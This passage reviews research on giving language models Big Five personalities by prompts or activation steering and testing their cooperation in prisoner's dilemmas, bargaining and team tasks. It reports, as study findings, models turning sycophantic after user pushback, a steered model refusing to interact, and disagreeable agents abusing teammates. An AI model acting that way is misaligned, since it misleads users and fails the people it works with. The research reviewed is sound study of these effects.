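The experiment used the second version in a dictator game, in which the model divided $100 between itself and a coworker. The experiment varied λ from −30 to 30 and changed the order of the sentences in the descriptions. The table shows how strongly λ correlated with the amount the model gave.

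| HEXACO trait | Correlation with amount given |
|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | 0.74 |
| Agreeableness | 0.49 |
| Emotionality (anxiety, need for support) | −0.03 |

With emotionality included, the order is still the same as in people. This is mildly encouraging, but a random ranking of three traits would match a sixth of the time. The sizes are not comparable with human correlations, because values as extreme as −30 and 30 exaggerate the contrast far beyond either description.

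### Whether steering escapes the circularity of prompts

Interpolative decoding is still circular, because the trait descriptions are still in the prompt. One sentence for high honesty-humility describes the model as never taking advantage of others. The result for agreeableness is less circular, since the paper's example of a concrete description is about having a short temper when someone misbehaves, which has no obvious connection to how to divide $100.

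The directions that Ong and colleagues used are less circular than the prompts in the previous section, because the texts they used gave only a trait's name and a percentage, and neither appeared in the game. But the direction still reflects whatever the model associates with the word "agreeableness", so the method has the same weakness as a prompt that gives only a trait score.

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested how much the source of a direction matters. They studied risk-taking instead of cooperation, in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models answered two questionnaires and did two gambling tasks. In one task they could turn over more cards, and in the other they could pump up a balloon further, for a bigger reward at the risk of losing it. The researchers counted an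 effect only if it was much larger than the effects of random directions.

| Source of the direction | Changed behaviour | Changed questionnaire answers |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking people or Big Five profiles | 0 of 40 tests | 31 of 40 tests |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in the task | 11 of 16 tests | 24 of 32 tests |
| The model's own choices in the task | 16 of 16 tests | Weak and inconsistent |

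Directions made from personality descriptions changed the models' self-descriptions but not their gambling, even at higher strengths. The instructions seemed to change both, but only 32 per cent of their effect on behaviour remained after Kocielnik and colleagues removed surface cues, such as a tendency to pick larger numbers. Directions made from a model's own choices had by far the largest effect on behaviour, but only 7 per cent of that effect remained in the other gambling task. So none of the three sources produced a general willingness to take risks.

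If cooperation worked the same way, steering along the agreeableness direction would not have changed Mistral-Nemo's moves. It did change them, possibly because Mistral-Nemo wrote out its reasoning before it chose. Steering affected every word of that reasoning, and in one sample reply the model praised a "history of kindness and harmony" before choosing to cooperate. Kocielnik and colleagues read the probability of each answer directly, so there was no written reasoning for steering to affect. Another possible reason is that agreeableness is closer in meaning to a move called "Cooperate" than a personality profile is to a number of cards.

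Ong and colleagues report no comparison with steering in random directions, so some of the change could come simply from disturbing the model. That is unlikely to explain most of it, because they steered each of the five traits up and down at the same strength and the effects differed considerably.

The method that Kocielnik and colleagues used to remove surface cues would also work for cooperation. A researcher could make a second direction from texts that call the model 100% or 0% cooperative, scale it to length 1 and call it c. Subtracting the part of the agreeableness direction that points the same way leaves

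v − (v · c) × c

where v · c measures how far v points along c. If steering with the remainder still raised cooperation, the effect would involve more than the link between the two words.

### Effects on other traits

Steering one trait often changes others. Blas and colleagues measured all five traits while gradually increasing the steering on one. In several Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, the average absolute correlation between the steered trait and the other four was between 0.4 and 0.7. Even a small change in the other traits can produce a high correlation if it is steady, so this figure doesn't show how much they changed, although Blas and colleagues interpret it that way. The steered trait changed the most.

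Agreeableness and conscientiousness rose and fell together in 10 of the 13 models they analysed, as the two traits tend to do in people. If this also holds for Mistral-Nemo, which they did not test, raising its conscientiousness probably made it more agreeable too, which could be why it cooperated more. Ong and colleagues could have checked by giving the steered model a questionnaire on all five traits.

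Researchers disagree about how much the directions overlap. Frising and Balcells found them nearly independent. *PERSONA* (2026) reports only modest side effects. When steering raised a model's score for "nervous" by 83.8 points, its score for "careless" rose by 15.4. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) found more overlap in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, where three dimensions captured 93 to 96 per cent of the variation among the five directions. Five unrelated directions would give 60 to 75 per cent, depending on the calculation, so the directions do overlap, but less than the 93 to 96 per cent figure suggests.

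Removing the overlap mathematically may not be enough to control each trait independently. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tried this in two models and concluded that fully independent control remained limited. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, cite this as evidence that directions can be geometrically independent and still have overlapping effects on behaviour.

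### Effects on competence

Steering a model too strongly can make it produce gibberish, as Frising and Balcells found when α went above 0.4 or below −0.4. This limit depends on how researchers scale the steering direction, so it can't be compared with the 3.5 that Ong and colleagues used. Milder steering can also interfere with a task. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) reports that a model steered towards low openness sometimes refused to interact.

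Within those limits, general ability seems to hold up fairly well. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues gave a steered Llama model with 8 billion parameters two standard tests, one of academic knowledge and one of science reasoning. Raising agreeableness lowered the knowledge score from 69.3 to 68.4 per cent and left the reasoning score at 84 per cent. The largest losses, six points on the reasoning test, came from lowering openness or raising extraversion.

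Such tests don't show whether a steered model still understands the game. In one sample reply from Ong and colleagues, the conscientious model described five years in prison as "extremely favorable" for the other player. In another, it called constant cooperation the best long-run strategy even against a player who always defects, which is false. The unsteered model also made mistakes, such as expecting to serve one year for defecting against a cooperator when it would have gone free. A few replies can't show whether steering made such errors more common. Asking the steered model before it plays what sentences each pair of moves would bring would help to show whether it cooperates out of kindness or because it misunderstands the game.

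## Agents with personalities in groups, negotiations and joint tasks

In most of the experiments so far, a model faced a single opponent and could not leave. In groups and negotiations, an agent can walk away from a defector, look for better partners or hold out for a better deal, and its personality may affect those choices too.

### One hundred agents on a plane

In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, Taisei Hishiki, Takaya Arita and Reiji Suzuki placed 100 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash on a square plane where distance represents social distance. In each of 500 steps, every agent chose to cooperate or defect and could move a short way in any direction. It then played a prisoner's dilemma with everyone nearby, using the same choice against all of them. Closer neighbours affected its score more.

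Before the adjustment for distance, two cooperators got 1 point each and two defectors lost 1 point each. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points and the cooperator lost 2. An agent with no neighbours scored 0, so being alone was better than mutual defection, and moving away from a defector often made sense.

Hishiki and colleagues gave each agent five trait scores from 0 to 1 in its prompt and told it that 0.5 was typical of a human. They drew the scores at random around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.16. This is close to the spread in people, whose agreeableness scores have a standard deviation of 0.72 on a scale from 1 to 5, or 0.18 of the scale's range. So this experiment did not exaggerate the differences between agents, unlike experiments that set a trait to its lowest and then its highest value.

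When agents could see a record of their last interaction with each neighbour, agreeableness correlated with cooperation at 0.55 and neuroticism at −0.23. In people, agreeableness correlates with cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma at about 0.05, and averaging over many rounds of the same game could raise this only to about 0.06.

Part of this gap comes from the way correlations work. Suppose that one standard deviation of a trait raises the cooperation rate by b percentage points, and that everything else makes individuals' rates vary with a standard deviation of s points. The correlation is then

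r = b / √(b² + s²)

If b is 5, the correlation is 0.16 when s is 30 and 0.55 when s is 7.5. People in an experiment differ in experience, mood, understanding of the rules and much else, so s is large. The 100 agents all ran the same model, so only their assigned scores, their positions and chance could make them behave differently. A trait can therefore correlate much more strongly with cooperation among agents than among people, even if it changes behaviour by the same amount in both. Cooperation rates at different trait levels would allow a fairer comparison of the effect's size.

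### Students in the same kind of game

In *An Online Experimental Framework for Cooperative Relationships*, Suzuki, Ito and colleagues (2018) had already run a similar game with students at Nagoya University. Players steered a dot with a mouse and pressed a key to switch between cooperating and defecting. They saw nearby cooperators in blue and defectors in red. One group had 23 students, 20 of whom completed a personality questionnaire, and the other had 13. Each group played four sessions of about ten minutes, with different payoffs and movement speeds.

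The table compares the two experiments. For the students, it lists only the statistically significant correlations that Suzuki and colleagues report.

| Traits and behaviour | Gemini agents | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and cooperation | 0.55 | None in eight sessions |
| Agreeableness and number of neighbours | 0.21 | 0.58 and 0.60 in two sessions |
| Agreeableness and movement | −0.22 | −0.52 in one session |
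| Extraversion and movement | 0.58 | 0.56 in one session |
| Neuroticism and cooperation | −0.23 | None in eight sessions |
| Neuroticism and switching between moves | Weakly negative | 0.57 to 0.58 in three sessions |

Hishiki and colleagues describe this as partial agreement that supports the validity of their model. In both agents and students, agreeable players had more neighbours and moved less, and extraverted players moved more. But the strongest link between a trait and cooperation in the agents was not found in the students. If the true correlation in people were 0.55, a session with 20 students would have had about a 70 per cent chance of detecting it. None of the four sessions did, but the same students played in all of them, so the sessions are not independent tests.

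Neuroticism is a clearer mismatch. Neurotic students in the second group kept switching between cooperation and defection, while neurotic agents switched slightly less than others and kept away from their neighbours. Hishiki and colleagues suggest that the model acts to limit its losses under uncertainty, whereas a nervous person would try different things. The agents' prompts may also encourage a stereotype, because agents can refer to their trait scores when deciding how to act, which people don't usually do. In an example from the paper, an agent with a neuroticism score of 0.8 defects, citing anxiety about exploitation "given my high neuroticism".

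The human results are too weak to settle either point. The questionnaire had only two items per trait, and the link between neuroticism and switching did not appear in the first group. Five traits, five measures of behaviour and eight sessions gave 200 possible correlations. Eighteen were significant, and about ten would be expected by chance. Some of the 18 also contradict the larger studies of people. For example, extraverted students in the first group cooperated much less than others in two sessions (a correlation of −0.61 in both), whereas the pooled correlation for extraversion is close to zero.

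### Memory and mixed personalities

Hishiki and colleagues also varied how many past interactions with each neighbour the prompt listed. Even with no history, agents could see what each neighbour was currently doing. The table shows cooperation rates, averaged over ten runs when agents had assigned traits and three when they did not.

| Past interactions listed | With assigned traits | Without traits |
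|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 96% |
| 1 | 26% | 83% |
| 2 | 14% | 75% |
| 3 | 8% | 51% |

With no history, cooperators gathered in large, stable groups, and the average agent had about 18 neighbours. With one past interaction, groups formed and broke up repeatedly, much as they did among the students. With three past interactions, agents with assigned traits scattered and averaged 2.5 neighbours, slightly fewer than random placement would give.

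Hishiki and colleagues think that a few disagreeable or neurotic agents start the collapse in cooperation by defecting. Their neighbours remember this and defect in return, and a longer memory gives agents more past defections to retaliate for. When agents have no assigned traits, the model's usual tendency to cooperate mostly prevents this, although about half of the cooperation still disappeared with the longest memory.

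This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not separate the effect of mixing personalities from the effect of giving agents a personality profile at all. A profile that includes a neuroticism score might make every agent more wary, including those with average scores. Giving all 100 agents a score of 0.5 on every trait would test this. If cooperation still collapsed, the few disagreeable agents could not be the cause.

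The students cooperated between 63 and 82 per cent of the time, although only their attention limited their memory. The agents without traits came much closer to this rate than the agents with traits. So the traits gave the agents individual differences like those of people but made the group behave less like the human groups. Different payoffs could explain some of this, since the students gained less by defecting against a cooperator than the agents did.

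The agents gave a short reason for each decision, and Hishiki and colleagues used software to rate the sentences about the past from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The average rating fell from 0.60 with no history to −0.24 with three past interactions. The same comparison for the first 30 steps alone showed a drop from 0.49 to −0.09, which they take as evidence that the model itself interprets longer histories more negatively. However, half of the agents started as defectors, so even the early histories contained many defections. A better test would be to show agents invented histories of different lengths with the same share of defections.

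### Personalities that evolve

In some simulations, personalities change over generations. *An Evolutionary Model of Personality Traits Related to Cooperative Behavior* (Suzuki and Arita, 2023) used a short personality description as each agent's gene. Llama 2 generated a move from each description for every possible history of the last two rounds. Agents that scored well had more offspring, and Llama 2 occasionally reworded a description to make it slightly more cooperative or selfish. In one run of 1,000 generations, cooperation rose above 70 per cent and later fell to about 10 per cent. The descriptions were all about cooperation and selfishness, and the study did not measure the Big Five.

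Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a Big Five questionnaire in *Dynamic Personality in LLM Agents*. Their agents reworded their own descriptions in at most ten words, without being told to become kinder or more selfish. After each generation, the descriptions of the 15 highest-scoring agents replaced those of the other 15. After 50 generations, most populations cooperated almost all the time or almost never. With GLM-4-Air, 25 of 50 runs ended in cooperation and 22 in defection. With DeepSeek-V3, 10 of 16 runs ended in cooperation and 5 in defection.

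| Trait | Correlation with cooperation, GLM-4-Air | Correlation with cooperation, DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Agreeableness | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Extraversion | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Neuroticism | −0.54 | −0.30 |

These figures are not comparable with human correlations because they show how a population's average questionnaire score and average cooperation rate change together across generations. Two averages that both drift in one direction will correlate strongly even if the link between them is weak. The questionnaire answers and the moves also come from the same description, so an agent described as "team-oriented with strong ethical values" will probably both report high agreeableness and cooperate.

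Still, the order of the traits differs between the two models, including when the traits are used to classify individual agents. Openness scores alone correctly sorted 93 per cent of GLM-4-Air agents into those that mostly cooperated and those that mostly defected, compared with 79 per cent for agreeableness. In DeepSeek-V3, openness sorted 60 per cent correctly and agreeableness 79 per cent. Zeng and colleagues suspect that differences in training data explain this. In people, the two traits are about equally weak predictors of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, so neither model's order is clearly wrong. But the results show that a trait ranking found in one model may not hold in another.

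### Personality types on a network

Xuan Qiu's *NetworkGames* uses the 16 Myers-Briggs types, which combine four either-or choices. Three of these roughly match Big Five traits: extraversion or introversion matches extraversion, sensing or intuition matches openness, and judging or perceiving matches conscientiousness. The fourth, thinking or feeling, is closest to agreeableness. None of the four corresponds to neuroticism.

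Qiu used a small Llama 3.2 model and had every personality type play every other in 20-round prisoner's dilemmas. The "feeling" types cooperated 76 per cent of the time and the "thinking" types 22 per cent. Within each group, the rates had a standard deviation of only 17 to 19 points, so the feeling/thinking distinction correlates with the cooperation rate at about 0.84, compared with 0.55 for agreeableness among the Gemini agents. The two correlations are not directly comparable, though, because every type is clearly either feeling or thinking, whereas most of the Gemini agents scored close to the average. Introverts cooperated slightly more than extraverts (52 against 46 per cent), and the other two distinctions made no significant difference.

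Some of Qiu's prompts mentioned cooperation directly, but that wording was not needed to produce the gap. The differences became slightly more extreme when Qiu's prompts gave only the name of the type. The model evidently already associates some types with cooperation. This rules out the simplest form of the circularity objection, but the model may still be reproducing a stereotype.

The agents' cooperation depended little on how their partners had behaved. Removing the record of earlier rounds left the average cooperation rate at about 49 per cent, although an average can hide changes that cancel out. By contrast, the Gemini agents' cooperation collapsed when they could see even one past interaction, and people mostly respond to their partners' behaviour after the first few rounds.

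Qiu then placed 50 agents on networks where each played only with the agents it was connected to. In one kind of network, a few agents had far more connections than the rest. When the five best-connected agents had a sociable feeling type, cooperation across the network averaged 68 per cent. It averaged 28 per cent when they had a commanding thinking type, and 44 per cent when types were assigned at random.

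Qiu concludes that hubs determine how the whole network behaves. This is partly because hubs take part in a large share of the games. The size of the effect also depends on the network. In one of two repetitions with new random networks, cooperative hubs raised cooperation only from 49 to 55 per cent. Uncooperative hubs lowered it considerably each time.

### Bargaining

In a negotiation, cooperation can mean making a concession or accepting an offer. In an early experiment, Yin Jou Huang and Rafik Hadfi (2024) found that agreeable agents made more concessions. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, by Aryan Keluskar, Amrita Bhattacharjee and Huan Liu, tested agreeableness in bargaining and in two kinds of teamwork. They gave every agent in a group the same personality, using seven adjectives. The disagreeable prompt included "very uncooperative" and "very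 selfish", so it was close to an instruction not to reach an agreement.

In the bargaining task, a buyer and a seller negotiated the price of a product. They could make offers, accept one or walk away. Each model played 100 times in each condition.

| Model | No personality | Very agreeable | Very disagreeable | Milder wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 71% | 1% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 26% | 0% | 7% |
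| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 60% | 0% | 10% |

The percentages show how often the two sides reached an agreement. Another table in the paper gives Claude's rate without a personality as 40 per cent, but both figures are far above zero. A fourth model, Grok-3, reached no agreements in any condition.

Keluskar and colleagues checked whether the disagreeable agents were simply refusing to make a deal. In a further condition, they told agents to keep making proposals but never accept one. Disagreeable GPT-4o agents moved away from their opening offer in 90 per cent of negotiations, close to the 95 per cent for agents without a personality. GPT-4o agents told never to accept moved in only 63 per cent. Claude moved in 36 per cent of negotiations when disagreeable and never when told not to accept. The disagreeable prompt therefore had a different effect from a ban on accepting offers, but the agents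 could still have been following the prompt's wording.

The milder wording described the agents as "direct, candid, independent-minded, skeptical of consensus" and more interested in efficiency than diplomacy. It did not mention selfishness, yet the agreement rate fell by more than half in all three models. This is better evidence that a personality description can change cooperation without naming the expected choice. However, some of the difference between the two prompts' results may come from the character described rather than the wording, since a candid person who doubts the consensus differs from an unkind and selfish one.

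The very agreeable prompt raised agreement rates by 34 percentage points in GPT-4o and 29 in Claude. Keluskar and colleagues say that high agreeableness significantly affected bargaining only in GPT-4o, but the confidence intervals in their table don't overlap for Claude either. Without an assigned personality, Claude accepted fewer than half of the deals. Making an already cooperative model more agreeable can therefore matter when the task leaves it room to cooperate more.

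A high agreement rate is not always good for the person an agent represents, because it doesn't measure who got the better price. If agreeable agents concede more, as Huang and Hadfi found, a tougher opponent might take advantage of them. This experiment didn't test agreeable agents against disagreeable ones, since the buyer and seller always had the same personality.

### Coding and research teams

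Keluskar and colleagues used the same prompts in two tasks where the agents shared a goal. In one, three agents wrote a computer game together. In the other, five agents discussed existing research and developed a new research idea. Another language model judged how many milestones each team completed.

When GPT-4o's coding teams were made disagreeable, acknowledgments of a teammate's contribution fell from 56 to 7 per cent of the classified remarks, and disagreements rose from almost none to 45 per cent. Claude's disagreeable agents became openly abusive, and one called another an "incompetent fool". DeepSeek's rarely disagreed or insulted anyone, but mostly made suggestions and ignored those of their teammates.

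The table shows the average number of milestones.

| Task and model | No personality | Very disagreeable | Milder wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Coding, GPT-4o | 11.1 | 9.5 | 10.6 |
| Coding, Grok-3 | 14.2 | 10.9 | 11.9 |
| Coding, DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.1 | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| Research, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.5 | 10.8 | 12.8 |
| Research, GPT-4o | 10.5 | 3.5 | 8.9 |
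| Research, Grok-3 | 17.0 | 11.8 | 12.4 |
| Research, DeepSeek V3.1 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 6.1 |

Of the four models, only Grok-3 completed significantly fewer coding milestones when it was disagreeable. On research tasks, every model except Claude completed significantly fewer. Keluskar and colleagues attribute the difference to what the agents produce. Code has to follow strict rules whatever the programmers think of each other, so a hostile conversation does less damage to it. A research idea has no such structure and depends more on the discussion. In bargaining, the agents also choose from a fixed set of actions, but a deal still requires one of them to accept an offer.

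The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the summary suggests. Grok-3 lost 23 per cent of its milestones in coding and 30 per cent in research, a small difference. Claude lost none in either. DeepSeek lost 27 per cent in coding, or 18 per cent with the lower baseline given elsewhere in the paper, and 40 per cent in research. Only GPT-4o shows a large difference, losing 14 per cent in coding and 66 per cent in research. The coding estimates are also imprecise. For GPT-4o, the confidence interval includes an effect about as large as the one in research.

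Keluskar and colleagues also found no significant fall in the quality of the code, but the scores had little room to fall. When the agents had no personality, GPT-4o's code averaged exactly 1 on a quality scale from 1 to 5. The coding and research teams also differed in size and subject, so the structure of the product is only one possible reason for the different results. A cleaner test would have the same agents design the same product twice, once as working code and once as a written proposal.

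In the coding task, the researchers also varied conscientiousness and openness. Neither produced the disagreement that low agreeableness did, and neither significantly changed the number of milestones. They did not try these traits in research or bargaining, where agreeableness mattered most. Conscientiousness might be expected to help human teams with coding in particular, but with only five coding tasks, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate benefit among the agents.

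The overall pattern loosely resembles the finding that a trait's effect in people depends on the situation, but this experiment compares kinds of teamwork and has no matching experiment with people.

### Teams with different personalities

One disagreeable member might help a team by questioning bad ideas before everyone agrees on them. Keluskar and colleagues tested this by placing a single disagreeable agent in the first, second or third position on a team whose other members had no assigned personality.

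| Task and model | No disagreeable agent | First | Second | Third | All disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, GPT-4o | 11.1 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| Coding, Grok-3 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 7.6 | 10.9 |
| Coding, DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.1 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 10.1 | 8.8 |
| Research, GPT-4o | 10.5 | 9.7 | 4.2 | 7.6 | 3.5 |
| Research, Grok-3 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 12.9 | 13.1 | 11.8 |
| Research, DeepSeek V3.1 | 9.8 | 6.1 | 7.7 | 4.0 | 5.8 |

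In all 18 combinations of model, task and position, the team with a disagreeable agent completed fewer milestones on average than the team without one. These averages don't support the researchers' claim that a team with a disagreeable agent in the lead position can slightly exceed the normal team. They also conclude that such a team can match the normal one, and recommend using a disagreeable agent as a critic. The agent usually did the least harm in the lead position, but not for DeepSeek. In Grok-3's coding teams, one disagreeable agent in a later position did more harm than a whole team of them. The researchers call this a pilot, and the differences between positions may be partly noise.

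The harm from a single member fits research on people. Keluskar and colleagues cite two meta-analyses of human teams, in which the agreeableness of the least agreeable member predicted the team's performance, and teams whose members differed widely in agreeableness tended to do worse. This is one of the few similarities between models and people that concern a whole group, though "very unkind, very uncooperative" describes someone much harder to work with than the least agreeable member of a typical office.

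Duan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Personality*, take a more favourable view of mixed teams. They gave each agent a high or low value on each of the five traits, for 32 possible personalities, using questionnaire items such as "Rarely get irritated" for low neuroticism. The agents answered factual questions and did creative tasks, first alone and then in teams that discussed their answers. The researchers report that diverse combinations of personalities produced collective abilities beyond those of single agents.

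Discussion gives each agent a chance to correct its mistakes, so a team can outperform its members for reasons unrelated to personality. Showing that diversity helps requires mixed teams to outperform single-personality teams of the same size whose members are equally capable. Ability has to be matched because personality also affected how well agents did alone. Those with high conscientiousness and openness answered more questions correctly, and disagreeable ones sometimes resisted answering at all.

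These tasks also gave agents no way to gain at a teammate's expense. They can show whether agreeableness makes an agent more useful to a team, but an agent that always helps its teammates with a quiz might still defect when it would benefit from doing so.

### Assumed traits and real ones

A simulation can show what would follow if agents had certain traits. Abián, Bernad and colleagues state the assumptions of their network model explicitly in *Individual and collective gains from cooperation and reciprocity*. One is that an agent's extraversion determines how many partners it tries to have. The model can show how networks of introverts and extraverts would develop under that rule, but it can't show that the rule is right, because the researchers assumed it.

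The rule linking personality to cooperation is harder to see in a language model. A negative correlation between neuroticism and cooperation is a finding about how Gemini uses a neuroticism score, though it can look like one about neurotic people because nobody told Gemini how the trait affects cooperation. The model may have learned a true fact about people, a common belief about them or something that applies only to stories, and running more simulations won't reveal which. Finding out requires people with measured traits to play under the same rules. Detecting correlations of 0.1 at the usual standards would take nearly 800 people, compared with 33 in the student experiment.

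Agents in a simulation may also fail to show the traits they are assigned. Kao and Volkova, in *Evaluating LLM Alignment under Big Five Personality Prompting*, told six models that they had a high or low level of one trait and then gave them a questionnaire. With high agreeableness, all six scored at least 4.4 out of 5. With low agreeableness, GPT-4o Mini scored 1.2, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite 2.1 and Claude 3 Haiku 3.4, which is above the middle of the scale. Most of the models did not agree with the statement that they insult people, even when assigned low agreeableness. A simulated population may therefore contain fewer disagreeable agents than its designer intended, and the number may depend on the model.

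Qiu suggests that social media companies could make their platforms more cooperative by encouraging kind behaviour in their best-connected users, but warns against applying the results to human society too readily. The warning is better justified than the suggestion, since the simulated users were small language models that hardly reacted to how others had treated them.

These experiments give direct evidence about groups of language model agents, whether or not people behave the same way. For example, anyone planning to run a team of GPT-4o agents can use the finding that a disagreeable prompt harms GPT-4o's research discussions. The finding may not apply to other models, since Claude's results in the same task did not change.

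## Whether a model's questionnaire scores predict its behaviour

Most of the experiments so far assigned traits to a model. Someone choosing a model for a job would more likely want to know how it behaves without a persona. A questionnaire is an easy way to ask, but the answers are only useful if a model that describes itself as agreeable also acts that way.

### Scores and behaviour in 12 models

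In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether questionnaire scores predict behaviour in 12 instruction-tuned models, ranging from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a Llama model with 405 billion. The models answered the 44-item Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. They also did four tasks that psychologists have linked to personality in people.

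| Task | What the model did | What to expect of agreeable people |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Chose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over, knowing that a bad card costs points and ends the game | Fewer cards |
| Social bias | Matched words such as "peace" and "hostile" to one of two social groups | Less stereotyping |
| Honesty | Answered a factual question, rated its confidence, then rated its confidence in the same answer again | Less overconfidence, more consistent ratings |
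| Sycophancy | Answered a moral dilemma with yes or no, then answered again after the user took the opposite view | More changes of answer |

The honesty task gives two measures, so there were five measures of behaviour. Each model took the full set of tests 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures. Han and colleagues then checked whether each model's behaviour changed with its trait scores, and whether it did so in the direction that research on people suggests.

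About 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a measure were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

If the scores were unrelated to behaviour, only about 5 per cent of the links should have been significant. Scores and behaviour therefore seemed to change together fairly often, perhaps because a different system prompt affected both, but the direction was unpredictable. Repeated runs of one model are also not fully independent, which makes false positives more likely.

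Agreeableness did best of the six traits. Its links with behaviour ran in the same direction as in people 62 per cent of the time, which is still within the range of chance. Among its significant links, the figure was 75 per cent. The results were inconsistent, however. For example, higher agreeableness went with more sycophancy in the six large models, as expected, but with less in the six small ones, and both results were significant.

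Larger models came somewhat closer to the human pattern. In the smaller Llama and Qwen models, 43 to 50 per cent of the links between questionnaire scores and behaviour ran in the same direction as in people, compared with 64 per cent in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 per cent in GPT-4o and 82 per cent in the largest Qwen model (235 billion parameters). Only the 82 per cent figure was clearly better than chance.

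The results for single models show whether, for example, GPT-4o behaves differently on runs in which it rates itself as slightly more agreeable. This is like giving one person the same questionnaire 27 times and checking whether small changes in the score match changes in behaviour. Research on people mostly compares different people, so a closer equivalent would be to test whether more agreeable models behave differently from less agreeable ones.

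### An agreeable persona that hardly changed sycophancy

Han and colleagues also gave the models agreeable personas, such as "You are a character who is agreeable, cooperative, empathetic." Self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, while sycophancy hardly changed. They used regressions to estimate, from a model's score, the odds that it had been given the persona. Each extra standard deviation of self-reported agreeableness multiplied those odds by about 52 (a coefficient of 3.95), while an extra standard deviation of sycophancy raised them by only 3 per cent (a coefficient of 0.03). Across three wordings of the persona, the coefficient for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, so the effect was small at most.

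This result and the experiments in which personas greatly changed play in the prisoner's dilemma can both be true, though they seem to conflict. None of these tasks is a cooperation game, so it is much less clear how an agreeable persona should act in them. The word "cooperative" in the persona above is almost the name of a move in the prisoner's dilemma. In the sycophancy task, an agreeable character might give way to please the user, but a compassionate one might stick to the answer that seems kinder to the people in the dilemma the task describes.

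Han and colleagues also tested a smaller difference in agreeableness than Sakai and colleagues did. Han and colleagues compared an agreeable persona with no persona, and instruction-tuned models tend to describe themselves as agreeable even without one. Sakai and colleagues set agreeableness to 1 and to 5, and most of the effect came from the low setting. A disagreeable persona might therefore have changed sycophancy more.

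Trait prompts can change behaviour outside the prisoner's dilemma when the trait is closely related to the act, as they did in the dictator game in *Interpolative Decoding*. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) also reports that Big Five prompts change models' performance on capability and safety tests. The persona experiment shows that a large rise in a model's agreeableness score is poor evidence that its behaviour has changed, but given these other results, it doesn't show that personas generally leave behaviour unchanged.

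### What the questionnaires measure in a model

One problem is that models tend to give socially desirable answers. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, point out that the wording of an item usually makes its subject obvious. A model can recognise "is helpful and unselfish with others" as a question about kindness and answer as a good assistant should. When Song and colleagues reworded items to hide the trait, the models answered items about the same trait less consistently. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, cites earlier research in which answers moved towards the desirable end by up to 1.2 standard deviations as models saw more items, with larger shifts in more capable models.

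Models may also favour high or low numbers whatever the item is about. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separated this response bias from the trait itself in 56 models. On a scale from 1 to 5, they calculated

trait = 3 + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − 3

F is the average answer to items that describe someone high in the trait, and R is the average answer, before reverse scoring, to items that describe someone low in it. If a model's average answer is 4 for both kinds of item, agreeing both that it is kind and that it is unkind, its trait score is 3, the middle of the scale, and its bias is 1. A questionnaire with only the first kind of item would give it a 4 for agreeableness.

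People who agree with the kind items usually disagree with the unkind ones, so for agreeableness, scores on the two sets of items have a correlation of −0.69. Across the 56 models, the correlation was +0.61, meaning that models that agreed more with the kind items also tended to agree more with the unkind ones. Meyer and colleagues estimate that response bias accounts for 81 to 90 per cent of the differences between models on the Big Five, compared with 9 to 16 per cent of the differences between people. Five models gave the same number for every item. But most of the 56 were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models were less biased, and their typical bias on agreeableness was about the same as the typical person's.

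The three OpenAI models that Sakai and colleagues tested scored about 4.25 on agreeableness. Socially desirable answers are a more likely explanation than response bias, because they push all nine agreeableness items in the same direction. Four of the items are reverse-scored, so choosing numbers one point too high throughout would raise the score by only a ninth of a point, which is too little to explain the result. The finding by Meyer and colleagues matters more for comparisons between models. Once response bias cancels out, most of the models they tested have trait scores near the middle of the scale, which leaves little difference between them that could predict behaviour.

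A model's scores also depend on the format of the questions. Contreras wrote two sets of items about the same tendencies, one made up of statements to agree or disagree with, the other of short scenarios with four possible responses. The two sets ranked 25 models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. Contreras also cites research in which paraphrasing the prompt gave the same model a nearly opposite profile.

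Finally, the standard questionnaires are decades old and widely published, so their items are probably in the models' training data. Han and colleagues reply that they tested for a coherent link between a model's answers and its actions, which seeing a questionnaire does not create. This is a reasonable defence of a negative result, because memorised answers could make a model's self-description consistent without changing what it does. For the same reason, consistent answers alone are weak evidence that a model has a personality.

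### The case for questionnaires

Serapio-García and colleagues make the main defence of personality tests for models. They compared two questionnaires, rated the models' posts, and compared the Big Five scores with 11 other tests that should be related to personality. However, the models answered those tests themselves, so agreement with the Big Five scores doesn't show how a model acts.

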